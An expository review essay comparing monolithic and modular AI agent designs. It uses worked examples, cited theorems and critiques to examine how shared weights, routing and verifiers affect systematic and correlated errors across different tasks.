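# Monolithic and modular AI agents, and the risk of systematic errors across different kinds of task

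## What counts as a monolithic or a modular agent, and what a systematic error is

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model works on a task over many steps. It takes in information, chooses an action, carries it out through software such as a search engine or a booking form, and uses the result to choose the next action. Designers can build an agent around one general model that handles every kind of task, or assemble it from specialised parts. They usually compare the two designs on cost and accuracy, but the two designs also differ in how many kinds of task a single fault can affect.

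A small British company might want an assistant to total the March payments in a ledger, find the deadline for giving notice under a contract, and book a flight to a meeting. In the first build, one model does everything. The ledger, the contract and the airline's pages all enter its context, which is the text a model uses to produce its next output, and the model decides each step itself. The second build has an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. It sends the ledger to a bookkeeping program, the contract to a model trained on legal documents, and the trip to a travel agent with access to a booking site. A verifier checks each output before the assistant uses it.

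Suppose the single model misreads the date 04/03, which in Britain means 4 March, as 3 April. This one mistake causes errors in three unrelated tasks: the model leaves a March payment out of the total, reports the notice deadline a month late and books the flight for the wrong month. The second build could make the same errors if its parts share a model or a tool. If the contract reader and the travel agent are the same underlying model with different instructions, both will probably misread the date. If they are different models, one may read it correctly, which gives the verifier a disagreement to investigate. A faulty date-reading tool shared by all the parts would do as much damage as the single model did.

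### Where the division lies

A monolithic agent is a system in which one model, in one running context, does all the perceiving, planning and acting for every kind of task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines a single-agent system similarly, by its "solitary reasoning locus". By that definition, a model that calls a calculator or criticises its own draft is still one agent, because one loop makes every decision. A modular agent divides its work among components with separate weights (the numbers a model learns in training), contexts or roles, and joins them through defined interfaces. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) lists the usual components: a model at the core, a memory, tools, and verifiers that examine a proposed action before the system executes it.

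Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, instead define a monolithic model as a single setting of the weights, which training chooses to minimise the average error over all tasks, with each task counting in proportion to its frequency. Kim and colleagues' definition depends on who makes the decisions, so a team of agents running on a single model is modular by their definition but monolithic by that of Liao, Li and colleagues. It therefore helps to ask whether a system is divided in its weights or in its decision-making.

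| Level of division | What the parts have separately | What they may still share | In the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one network | Groups of weights, only some of which act on a given word | The training run and the context | One model that activates different weights for different words |
| Between models | All their weights | Training data and methods | A legal model beside a travel model |
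| Between contexts of one model | Instructions, tools and working text | All their weights | One model under three sets of instructions |
| Between organisations | Operators, rules and records | A message protocol, sometimes a supplier | The company's agent dealing with the airline's agent |

Mixture-of-experts networks are divided at the first level, though from outside they look like one model. The last level is the least settled. Alenezi (2026), in *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems*, expects agents to develop as web services did, through shared protocols and typed contracts between systems, and lists connecting agents across platforms as an open problem. Two organisations can also rent the same model without knowing that they share it, which makes their systems less separate than they appear.

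Most current teams of agents divide at the third level. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes each agent by its base model, standing instructions and tools. A team is homogeneous if all its agents have the same base model and heterogeneous otherwise. Most existing frameworks are homogeneous, so their teams are modular in context but monolithic in weights.

The same paper gives a proof that one copy of the model can stand in for a homogeneous team. The single copy plays the roles in turn. At each step it receives the instructions for the current role together with the history so far, and writes the next message. The proof needs three conditions:

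- a tool always returns the same result for the same input;
- the rule that picks the next role depends only on the visible history and the tools' outputs;
- the model picks its words deterministically, or both arrangements use the same random draws.

Under these conditions both arrangements put the same question to the same model at every step, so they produce the same distribution of transcripts.

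The argument assumes that each role sees what the single copy would see, but real teams often withhold part of the history. In the experiments, the single copy kept the whole conversation. With GPT-4o mini, an older small model, the researchers ran two automatically designed workflows on six benchmarks. The single copy scored within two points of the team in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception was on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, where one workflow's score fell from 72.1 with the team to 68.4 with the single copy. With the small open model Qwen-3 8B, the same workflow's score on a programming test rose from 86.8% to 90.5%. What each role sees therefore affects scores somewhat, in either direction, but the roles have no knowledge that the single copy lacks.

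One of the most common reasons for dividing an agent is to have its work checked. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a single agent "a single point of failure" and recommends a second agent to verify or independently re-derive its results. If the second agent is the same model in a fresh context, it can catch errors that came from the first context, such as a mistake in the flight booking caused by a misleading sentence in the contract, but it shares any error that comes from the weights. Separate contexts and separate weights guard against different faults, so an experiment that separates only one of them is weak evidence about the effect of separating the other.

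### Systematic, random and correlated error

The vocabulary comes from measurement and safety engineering. The JCGM, which maintains the international vocabulary of metrology, defines systematic error as the component of measurement error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" over repeated measurements. The rest is random error. Engineers emphasize the cause. Electropedia, the dictionary of electrical standards, defines a *systematic failure* (2014) as one that follows deterministically from a cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or similar factors. In *Failures and Failure Classification*, Lundteigen and Rausand contrast this with random hardware failure, which occurs at an unpredictable time because of wear and similar processes.

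The definition for agents combines the two traditions. A systematic error recurs whenever its cause is present, so repeating the attempt does not average it out. The misread date is an example, because ten runs over the ledger give ten totals with the same payment missing. If the model instead skips a line in one run out of ten, the error is random, and the most frequent total is correct. Systematic errors do more harm when nobody has noticed them. Once known, they are often easy to fix, in this case by rewriting every date with the month in letters.

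Two or more systems have correlated errors when they err together more often than their separate error rates would predict. If two models each misread ten contracts in a hundred and their errors are independent, both will misread the same contract about once in a hundred. If this happens six times in a hundred instead, the second model is a much poorer check on the first than its 90% accuracy suggests. Shared training text could cause this, and so could a few badly drafted contracts that almost any reader would misread. A model can also have a systematic error that the other lacks, as when one reads dates in the American order and the other in the British order.

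Language models make it harder to say what a repetition is. With its randomness turned off, a model gives nearly the same output to the same input every time, so a slip that hangs on an accident of wording will look systematic until someone rewords the question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, drew at least 30 samples for each question with different random seeds, and on two multiple-choice benchmarks they also varied the worked examples in the prompt. They then split the error into two parts:

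$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the tendency toward a particular wrong answer, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, for a model that makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, for a model that makes only inconsistent ones. They found that larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings, which would mean that systematic error makes up a smaller share of the larger models' total error.

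That finding depends on the measure. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) attributes this to how the method averages the samples. When each sample is one definite answer, the average puts almost all its weight on the most frequent answer. If that answer is correct, the bias vanishes and all the remaining error counts as variance. A model that is right 29 times in 30 therefore scores close to 1 on that question, as does a model that is right 16 times in 30. Summing over questions before dividing reduces this effect, because a question with one wrong answer adds little to either sum, but does not eliminate it. In the re-measurement, the original score was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in two model families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Four alternative measures all fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family, so the trend with size is unsettled. A simpler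 test for a single question is to ask it many times in different wordings and check whether the most frequent answer is wrong.

### Three meanings of scalability

Advocates of both designs call theirs scalable, but they often mean different things. One meaning is that the agent can take on more kinds of task. Tasks are heterogeneous when their best methods differ, as they do for arithmetic, legal reading and web navigation. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes two sources of heterogeneity. Domains have their own knowledge, tools and operating rules, and tasks within a domain need different procedures. Its example is Tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents whose retail and airline settings have different tools and policies. An agent could handle more kinds of task by using a larger model with broader training or by adding specialists.

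Scalability can also mean that the agent copes with longer tasks. A ledger of 40,000 lines is the same kind of task as a ledger of 40, but it puts far more text into the context and leaves more steps at which something can go wrong. The third meaning is that results improve as the system gains agents. Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off between a single agent, which keeps one memory stream with full access to everything that has happened, and a team, which can explore in parallel but must compress its information into messages. Scaling in one sense implies little about scaling in the others. For example, adding ten copies of the contract reader lets the system read ten more contracts at once but doesn't make any copy better at bookkeeping.

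### Ancestry

The argument for building in parts is older than language models. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) describes two watchmakers whose watches have about a thousand parts each. Tempus assembles each watch in one piece, and it falls apart if the telephone interrupts him before he finishes. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses very little work when he is interrupted. Simon calculates that if the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred at each part, Tempus needs about four thousand times as long as Hora to complete a watch.

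Simon then describes systems that are *nearly decomposable*. In the short run each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way. He pictures a building with well-insulated rooms, each split into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, while the rooms take days to even out. By this standard, the assistant's three jobs divide well only if little passes between them, and they divide badly if the contract sets the date of the trip. Hora's method in the watchmaker story protects him against interruptions, which are random, but it would not have helped him if every gear had come from the same faulty batch.

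Marvin Minsky applied the idea to minds in his book *The Society of Mind*. Its *Prologue* proposes that a mind consists of many small agents, each of which can do only something simple that needs no thought. In the section *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, he writes that the power of intelligence stems from "our vast diversity, not from any single ...", because when one method fails, the mind can try a different kind. The essay *Examining the Society of Mind* warns against picturing this society as a human community, since people are general-purpose and Minsky's agents are highly specialised. A team of copies of one language model is closer to a human community, and it lacks the variety of methods that Minsky's argument relied on.

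Roboticists disagreed about how to divide a robot's control system into modules. Builders of mobile robots had usually arranged sensing, mapping, planning and motor control in a chain, which needs every link before the robot can run. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the system by behaviour instead. The lowest layer avoids contact with objects, the next wanders about, and the one above that heads for distant places that look reachable. Each layer, together with those beneath it, forms a complete working controller. A higher layer can override the outputs of a lower one, but the lower one keeps running, so the robot still behaves sensibly if the higher layer produces nothing in time. The modules share no global memory. An agent that passes work from planner to executor to verifier is closer to the chain than to Brooks's layers.

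*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the systems that gave language models parts of this kind, built at the company AI21 Labs. A router, a component that decides which model or specialist receives an input, sent each request to an "expert", which could be another neural network, a database or a calculator. If no expert fitted, the request went to the general model. GPT-3, a leading model of the time, got 25.5% of four-digit additions right and 9.3% of five-digit ones, whereas the router, trained only on one-digit sums, passed additions of up to nine digits to the calculator without error. After training only on numbers written in digits, however, the system answered just 15.6% of the problems correctly when the numbers were written as words. Every error arose at the interface, where the system passed the calculator the wrong numbers or the wrong operation.

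### Three positions

Liao and colleagues argue for specialisation because real tasks differ too much for one setting of the weights to handle them all well. They think a system should route each task to a component suited to it. Defenders of the single general agent reply that one model, trained broadly enough and given the whole context, handles the mix of tasks better than components that share their work only through messages. A third group would run several systems of different origin on the same problem and have them check one another, in the hope that they don't all tend to make the same errors.

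## The case for specialised components

Liao and colleagues make the most ambitious case for specialisation. They set out to prove that a system of specialists must outperform a single model on the mix of tasks found in the real world. Their argument starts from Wolpert and Macready's No Free Lunch theorem, which holds that no learning algorithm outperforms any other when averaged over every conceivable task. An algorithm does well on some tasks only because its built-in assumptions fit them, and it does worse on tasks where they don't.

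The theorem gives specialisation less support than it seems to. It averages over all tasks, including those whose answers follow no pattern. A router with five specialists is itself a learning algorithm, so on that average it does no better than one model. Liao and colleagues accept that real tasks obey physical and semantic constraints, but then the theorem no longer applies, and one learner with suitable assumptions could in principle do well on all of them. Their case therefore depends on their other two arguments, that a single set of weights has to compromise between tasks and that specialists need far less data.

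### The Average Trap

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $L_k(\theta)$ for the loss on task $k$, and $\alpha_k$ for that task's share of the mix. A monolithic model settles on the one setting $\theta^*$ that minimises the weighted sum of the losses:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta)=\sum_k \alpha_k L_k(\theta)$$

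A specialist would settle at its own task's best setting, $\theta_k^*$. The slope of $L_k$ is zero there, so the loss nearby depends mainly on the curvature $H_k$, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away. A Taylor expansion around that point gives the loss of the monolithic model on the task:

$$L_k(\theta^*)\approx L_k(\theta_k^*)+\tfrac12(\theta^*-\theta_k^*)^\top H_k(\theta^*-\theta_k^*)$$

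Multiplying by $\alpha_k$ and adding up the tasks gives the specialists' average loss plus a penalty:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta^*)\approx\sum_k\alpha_kL_k(\theta_k^*)+\tfrac12\sum_k\alpha_k(\theta^*-\theta_k^*)^\top H_k(\theta^*-\theta_k^*)$$

If every task has exactly one best setting and these settings differ, the penalty is greater than zero. Liao and colleagues call this the Average Trap.

A model with a single weight illustrates the effect. Let task A have the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$, with curvature 1 and its optimum at 0, and let task B have the loss $\tfrac92(\theta-1)^2$, with curvature 9 and its optimum at 1. If the tasks are equally common, the slope of the total loss is $\tfrac12\theta+\tfrac92(\theta-1)$, which is zero at $\theta=0.9$. Task A then has a loss of 0.405 and task B a loss of 0.045, so the mean is 0.225, whereas two specialised models would each have a loss of zero.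 Task A accounts for 90% of the loss because task B's higher curvature moves the shared optimum closer to its own. The resulting error is systematic because it comes from the shared weight. Task A would have to be nine times as common as task B for the shared optimum to be at the midpoint, $\theta=0.5$.

The penalty's existence is more certain than its size. The expansion is accurate only when the optima are close together. If $\lambda$ is the smallest curvature and $\rho$ bounds how fast the curvature changes, the quadratic term is guaranteed to exceed the remainder only at distances below $3\lambda/\rho$. The argument is about very different tasks, whose optima may be much further apart.

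A more serious problem is that a model can often tell which task it has. Give the toy model an extra input $z$, equal to 0 for task A and 1 for task B, and let its setting be $a+bz$. With $a=0$ and $b=1$ it solves both tasks perfectly, so the tasks now share a best setting and the condition for the trap fails. The assumption of a single optimum per task fails too, because on task A alone any value of $b$ works equally well. In a language model, the instruction and the document serve as $z$. A ledger looks different from a contract, so a large network can respond to them differently without averaging anything.

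Liao and colleagues reply that the conclusion holds in real networks as long as the tasks' gradients, the directions in which training pushes the weights, contain conflicting components. Such conflicts can slow training, but they don't show that it ends in a compromise, since every task's gradient is zero at a shared optimum. In their next argument they even assume a model large enough to fit all its training data, so one setting of its weights minimises every task's training loss at once. They also allow that tasks may overlap, and estimate that if all the tasks share a fraction $\gamma$ of the relevant features, the penalty shrinks to $1-\gamma$ of its full size. How much negative transfer, the loss of performance on one task caused by training on another, occurs in practice therefore has to be measured.

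A better argument for the trap is that training may miss a good shared setting even if one exists. Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*. Their data fall into clusters. The correct answer in each cluster combines its own component with a shared one, which some clusters add and others subtract, so that it cancels over the whole dataset. They measure difficulty by the information exponent $k$, the order of the first non-zero term in the target function's expansion in a standard series of polynomials. Learning generally takes about $d^{\,k-1}$ examples for inputs of dimension $d$, so raising the exponent by one multiplies the data needed by $d$. The exponent is low within each cluster and higher for the task as a whole.

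An ordinary network trained by gradient descent fails to detect the clusters. A mixture of experts succeeds because its experts start from different random weights, and some align slightly with one cluster or another. The router learns from these small differences where to send each input, and each expert then learns an easier problem. The clusters are visible in the inputs, so the ordinary network has the information that would resolve the conflict between gradients but doesn't use it. However, Kawata and colleagues designed the task so that the gradients would conflict, and they train the mixture in four separate phases. The theorem also concerns groups of weights inside one network, so it gives little direct support for using a team of separate agents.

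### How much data specialists save

The second argument concerns the number of examples a learner needs. If $D$ numbers describe each input, examples spread out very thinly as $D$ grows, and a learner that assumes only that similar inputs have similar answers improves slowly. Liao and colleagues take its error after $N$ examples to be about $N^{-1/D}$. They then suppose that real inputs belong to $K$ tasks, each of which varies in only $d$ directions, and that a perfect router divides the examples equally among $K$ specialists:

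$$E_{\text{single}}\approx N^{-1/D}\qquad\qquad E_{\text{routed}}\approx K\left(\frac{N}{K}\right)^{-1/d}$$

If we ignore constants and take a million examples, $D=10$, $d=2$ and $K=5$, the single learner's error is about 0.25 and the routed system's is about 0.011. An error of 0.1 requires ten billion examples for the single learner and 12,500 in total for the specialists.

Each extra dimension in $D$ multiplies the data the single learner needs by ten, so the amount it needs grows exponentially with dimension. The paper also states as a theorem, without proof, that the routed system's error decays "exponentially faster" as data or parameters increase. Its formulas contradict this, because both errors fall as powers of $N$. In the example, the ratio between them grows as $N^{0.4}$, so increasing that ratio tenfold takes about 316 times as much data.

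The numbers also depend on the rate used. Liao and colleagues cite a lower bound of $N^{-1/(2+D)}$ for noisy data, and their tasks include noise. With that rate, and the matching one for the specialists, the errors become about 0.32 for the monolithic agent and 0.24 for the specialists, so most of the advantage disappears. That comparison understates the specialists' advantage, because the formula adds up their errors even though each input goes to only one of them. Their average error per input is about 0.047.

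A bigger weakness is the assumption that only the routed system can exploit the low dimension of the tasks. Nakada and Imaizumi (2019), in *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, prove that a single deep network does so as well. Its mean squared error falls at the rate

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $\beta$ is the smoothness of the function and $d$ is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data actually vary. No method can achieve a better exponent in the worst case. The difference between $d$ and $D$ is large in practice. The handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset have 784 pixels each, and three ways of estimating their intrinsic dimension gave values between 13 and 37.

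This matters for the routing argument because a union of several sets has the same dimension as its highest-dimensional member. Two lines at right angles span a plane, but data lying on them are still one-dimensional. Liao and colleagues say that the dimension a monolithic model must handle grows as tasks are added, but this is true only of the space the tasks span, not of the data. In the example, the single network's error would fall at the same rate as the specialists', and any remaining difference would be in the constants.

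The same holds for transformers, the architecture behind language models. In *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, Havrilla and Liao (2024; a different Liao) prove an error bound in which $D$ and the number of local patches needed to cover the data appear only as multiplying factors, while $d$ alone sets the exponent. They also trained small language models, with 125 million parameters, on three datasets, and their theory predicted the exponent for how fast error falls with more data to within 0.02. However, these theorems describe the best-fitting network of a given size, which gradient descent may not find, and Kawata and colleagues exploit this gap.

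The remaining advantage of specialised components is mostly a saving in computation. In *On the Expressive Power of Mixture-of-Experts for Structured Complex Tasks*, Wang and E (2025) prove that mixtures of experts also achieve the low-dimensional rate. They acknowledge earlier proofs that dense networks, which use all their weights on every input, can do so under somewhat stricter conditions. For similar accuracy, however, a dense network has to activate more parameters, by a factor roughly equal to the number of experts. Stacking layers of experts increases the benefit. With four experts in each of about 20 layers, a network can represent a function with $4^{10}$ separate pieces, around a million, provided that each sub-task depends on only a few of the inputs.

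Dividing a system into modules may also save training data when one input contains several problems. A message that includes a ledger, a contract and a travel request varies in all the ways its three parts do, so its intrinsic dimension is high even if each part is simple. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, study targets that are sums of simple functions, each depending on a few directions of the input. In their model, the number of examples an undivided network needs grows exponentially with the input's dimension, but the number a modular network needs doesn't depend on it if each module receives only a low-dimensional part of the input.

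Modules help when they match the structure of the problem, but the system has to learn that structure, which is hard to do in training. On a task of fitting sums of sine waves, an ordinary modular network did worse than a monolithic one because training didn't align its modules with the parts of the problem. Boopathy and colleagues then used a separate learning rule to choose each module's starting point, and the resulting network needed less data than either of the others. In a nonlinear version of the task, the test loss was 1.30 for the monolithic network, 0.56 for the ordinary modular one and 0.39 for the modular one with the new rule. Even with the new rule, the amount of data needed grew with the dimension of the task.

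### The cost of choosing the wrong specialist

The discussion so far has assumed a perfect router. Liao and colleagues define routing regret as the extra loss from using the chosen specialist instead of the best one, averaged over all inputs. It is roughly the router's error rate times the penalty for a mismatch. They estimate that the error rate of a neural router scales as $\sqrt{K/N_{\text{router}}}$, where $N_{\text{router}}$ is the number of examples used to train the router, while that of a decision-tree router grows only with the logarithm of $K$. They therefore recommend trees when routing data are scarce, and neural routers when data are plentiful and the boundaries between tasks are irregular.

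The paper models the mismatch penalty as $1-1/\sqrt K$ of the largest possible loss, where $K$ is the number of specialists, because finer specialisation leaves each specialist less able to handle a stray input. If the largest loss is 1, five specialists and 10,000 routing examples give a regret of about 0.012, slightly more than the specialists' own error of 0.011. But the formula understates the penalty. The wrong specialist works only with the part of the input that lies in its own subspace, and the paper calculates the missing part by subtracting the length of the part used from the length of the whole input. The two parts are at right angles, so the calculation should use Pythagoras's theorem, which raises the regret to about 0.020. Only tests can establish how often real routers choose badly.

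Liao and colleagues combine the two sources of error and conclude that the total error is U-shaped, falling as specialists are added and rising once routing mistakes dominate. They label the specialists' error as the part that falls with $K$, but their expression for it, a constant times $K/N^{1/d}$, rises with $K$ when $d$ is fixed. The U-shape appears only if each new specialist also makes the others' tasks simpler. One of their assumptions implies this, because the tasks divide the full $D$-dimensional space between them and each specialist gets about $D/K$ dimensions.

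The table uses the earlier formulas with a million training examples, $D=10$, 10,000 routing examples and all constants set to 1.

| Number of specialists | Specialists' error if each handles 10/K dimensions | Specialists' error if each handles 2 dimensions | Routing regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.251 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.145 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 7 | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
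| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.032 | 0.022 |

If the dimension shrinks, the total is lowest at about seven specialists. If it stays at two, both parts of the total rise with every added specialist, and a single learner does best. Real systems probably lie between these cases. In the small company's assistant, splitting the contract reader into one for leases and one for employment contracts might make contracts easier to read, but adding a travel specialist wouldn't.

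### Errors in a network of agents

Most agents pass the output of one part to the next, rather than only picking one specialist. Liao and colleagues represent such a system as a graph of agents connected by arrows that never form a loop. Each arrow's sensitivity is how much the receiving agent's output changes when the sending agent's output changes slightly. Multiplying the sensitivities along a path shows how much an error grows or shrinks on its way to the final result. Adding these products over all paths from an agent to the final result gives that agent's weight. The system's error is approximately the sum of each agent's own error times its weight.

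Suppose one tool reads dates for the ledger, the contract and the trip, and every sensitivity is 1. The tool has a weight of 3, and the agent that fills in the booking form has a weight of 1. If a verifier stops four fifths of any date error on the contract path, the tool's weight falls to 2.2. It therefore makes sense to put checks after long chains and before critical decisions, where they reduce accumulated error the most.

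The model is much weaker as a proof that divided systems are superior. It relies on derivatives, so it suits small changes in continuous quantities, not errors such as reading March as April. The superiority theorem requires the sum of the weights to be finite, which is true of any finite graph without loops whose sensitivities are finite. But the size of the sum is what matters, and the theorem sets no limit on it. Liao and colleagues attribute the frequent failures of existing multi-agent systems to badly designed graphs. That explanation will fit any failure unless someone can measure the weights before running the system.

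### More than one kind of memory

Wheeler and Jeunen (2025) draw on psychology to propose a similar design in *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need*. Repetition builds procedural memory, such as the ability to play a practised piece on the piano. They compare this to a language model's training, which rewards the model for continuing familiar patterns, and argue that designers are using this one kind of cognition for tasks that need several. People also have episodic memory of particular events, semantic memory of facts separate from the occasions when they learned them, and the ability to associate experiences that occurred far apart.

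The shortage matters most in what the psychologist Robin Hogarth called *wicked* learning environments, where rules shift and feedback is late or ambiguous. Chess, by contrast, is a *kind* environment, with stable rules and clear feedback. Wheeler and Jeunen give the example of a shopper who leaves a website just after receiving recommendations. The shopper may be dissatisfied, distracted or undecided, and a model that starts each session afresh can't compare this visit with earlier ones. Retraining the model on every customer's history would be expensive and could make it worse at tasks it had already learned.

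They propose a separate learner that records which approaches work for each customer. It uses Thompson sampling, which chooses each option in proportion to the probability, given the evidence, that it is the best, so uncertain options still get some trials. The learner passes a summary to the language model, which writes the message. The full design has a semantic module for structured knowledge, an associative module for links between experiences, and the language model as the procedural module.

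The argument for lasting memory is good, because a model whose weights stay fixed while it works can't retain what it learned from a customer last month unless something outside the model stores it. Wheeler and Jeunen's claims about reasoning are weaker. They infer from the architecture that language models struggle to chain inferences, but current models routinely chain them. They also report no experiment that compares their design with a single model.

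A single agent can also keep notes. The company's assistant could record that a supplier writes dates in the British order and check the note next time. It would still be monolithic by Kim and colleagues' definition, because one loop would make every decision. Wheeler and Jeunen go further and say language models should be components and "not central controllers". Their evidence supports adding a memory, but it doesn't show that control should move out of the language model.

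### Replacing, testing and isolating parts

Dividing a system into parts has practical benefits that don't depend on theorems about learning. A team can replace one part without rebuilding the rest, test it alone, and limit the damage when it fails. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) argues that progress in agents will depend as much on the design of the surrounding system as on stronger models, and calls for architectures that people can audit and verify part by part.

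*AINTMA* (2026) describes how components can be replaced in a six-agent system that manages software testing. In early versions, all the agents read and wrote a common data store. During retraining runs, two agents sometimes read different versions of it, which caused bugs that were hard to trace. After the third such bug, the developers gave each agent one capability behind a versioned interface and let agents communicate only through explicit messages. Over 18 months of changes, updating one agent's model stopped causing problems for the others.

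That benefit requires the interface to capture everything the other parts depend on. The agents in *AINTMA* check that each output has the right format, but a new contract reader could return dates in a valid format with the day and month swapped. The account also comes from the system's own builders and doesn't compare it with a monolithic system, so it shows only that strict boundaries work better than loose ones within a divided system.

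Testing an agent's parts separately assumes that a part's quality carries over to the whole. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption in *AgentSpec* by fixing the interfaces between perception, memory, reasoning, reflection and action, then swapping modules in and out. In a simulated delivery job using GPT-5 mini, a more structured memory called MemoryBank raised hourly profit from 8.54 to 30.67 with ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with actions, and from 6.18 to 26.78 with a method that plans before acting. With plain step-by-step reasoning, better memory brought smaller and less consistent gains.

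The value of a memory module therefore depended on the reasoning module that used it, and the best combination varied between test environments. Chen and colleagues found that modules trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, worked best when they were trained within the system they would later run in. Such modules are harder to replace, because a change to the surrounding system means they no longer run in the conditions they were trained for. A company that replaces its assistant's contract-reading module with one that has a higher test score still has to test the whole assistant again.

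The case for isolation rests on weaker assumptions. If the contract reader has no access to the bank account, its mistakes can't cause a payment unless another component with access acts on its output unchecked. This is true whatever model it uses. Separate components can also leave separate records, which should make faults easier to trace. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents in digital and physical settings, lists isolated tools and clearer boundaries of responsibility among the benefits of division, but warns that division can also make it harder to see which component made an important choice.

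The review concludes that dividing a system into specialised components is easiest to defend when the components have different permissions, models, sensors or owners, or expertise that someone can verify independently. A payment agent with its own credentials is one example. Giving the same model separate "lawyer" and "accountant" instructions does not create this kind of difference, though the two roles together may search more widely.

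## The case for one general agent

If the "lawyer" and the "accountant" in a team are the same model with different instructions, they may not need to be separate. One agent could follow both sets of instructions without having to summarise the contract for a colleague. The best-studied argument for a single agent is that it keeps all the evidence in one context. Its defenders also make two older arguments, that skills learned on one task help on others and that training a system as a whole uses the final result to correct every stage.

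### General methods and shared skills

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that make use of growing computing power are the most effective in the end. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built human knowledge of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but programs that relied on search and learning overtook theirs as computation got cheaper. Defenders of the general agent think that dividing the work by hand repeats this mistake. A designer who sends every contract to a reader, then a planner, then a checker has fixed one way of doing the work, and a stronger model might find a better one.

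Sutton's examples are evidence against hand-built structure, but not against modules themselves. A router that learns from data which specialist to use is also a general method. *AppCopilot* (Fan, Dang and colleagues, 2025), a report on agents that operate phones, describes OpenAI's GPT-5 as a system that routed requests between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned for longer. Users were often using both models when they thought they were using a single general one.

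*A Generalist Agent* (Reed et al., 2022) introduced DeepMind's Gato, a network of about 1.2 billion parameters trained on text, images, button presses and robot movements, all converted into a single stream of tokens. With the same weights, Gato could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks, which is far from mastery. Much of its training data came from specialist agents, so it depended on the kind of system it might replace. The evidence that skills carried over between tasks was also mixed. For example, training on the other tasks didn't help Gato learn the Atari game Boxing. General language models have since strengthened the case for one general agent, because one model can now read contracts, write programs and plan trips.

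### Training on the final result

End-to-end training adjusts every stage of a system according to how good the final result is. Suppose the small company's assistant has a separate date reader, and its builders train it to copy dates exactly. It gets a perfect score for copying 04/03, even though the bookkeeping program requires a date that specifies which number is the month. If the builders trained it on the final total instead, the missing March payment would lower the date reader's score too, and it would learn to specify the month.

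Fan and colleagues say phone agents are inaccurate partly because errors accumulate in systems that aren't trained end to end. One alternative they describe, UI-TARS, is a model that takes a screenshot and directly outputs a tap or keystroke. It outperformed GPT-4o and the Claude models of its time on tests of operating a device through its screen. Their own system, AppCopilot, has an end-to-end model for individual actions but still uses several agents to make decisions.

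A team can also be trained end to end. Most teams today are models joined only by prompts, so a bad final result doesn't change how any member works. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that this is unlikely to last. Joint training would remove much of the single agent's advantage here, but parts that learn to work inside one system are harder to move to another, as Chen and colleagues found with their interchangeable modules.

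### Cognition's argument and its revision

In June 2025 Walden Yan, co-founder of Cognition, which sells the software-writing agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. It is the best-known case for a single agent from a company that builds agents. The guide *Cognition / Devin* quotes his view that context engineering, the work of giving a model the right text to act on, is "effectively the #1 job" of people who build agents. He argued that agents should share the full record of earlier work, because a summary leaves out decisions that affect the next step. He also warned that every action contains unstated decisions, which can conflict when several agents act at once.

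In Yan's example, two agents split the work of copying Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between pipes. One builds the background and the other builds the bird. The first might draw scenery that belongs in Super Mario Bros., while the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. A third agent would then have to combine two pieces that don't fit. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a session with Yan, compares this to a game of telephone. Giving both agents full instructions would prevent some misunderstandings, but they could still choose clashing styles because neither sees the other's choices as they work. A single agent makes those choices one after another and can see all the earlier ones.

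For very long tasks, Yan suggested using a separate model to compress the history. timkellogg.me's *The Case Against Multi-Agents* (2025) objected that this is already a multi-agent system. The objection is right if a component with its own context counts as an agent. The compressed history is also the kind of summary that Yan distrusted.

In April 2026 Yan revised his position. Cognition now says that "a narrower class works", meaning systems in which one agent makes all the changes and the others advise. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes the main example, in which one copy of Devin writes code and another reviews it without seeing the first copy's history. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, and about 58% of these bugs are severe.

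This success conflicts with Yan's earlier advice to share the full record. Cognition says the reviewer helps because hours of work leave the coder with a long, cluttered context, and models reason better about a short set of changes. The reviewer can also question a bad instruction that the coder followed. The coder then uses its fuller knowledge to discard comments that go against the user's wishes. The figures come from Cognition, which sells the product, and ZenML reports no test in which the coder rereads its own work, so the figures don't show how much of the benefit comes from the fresh context.

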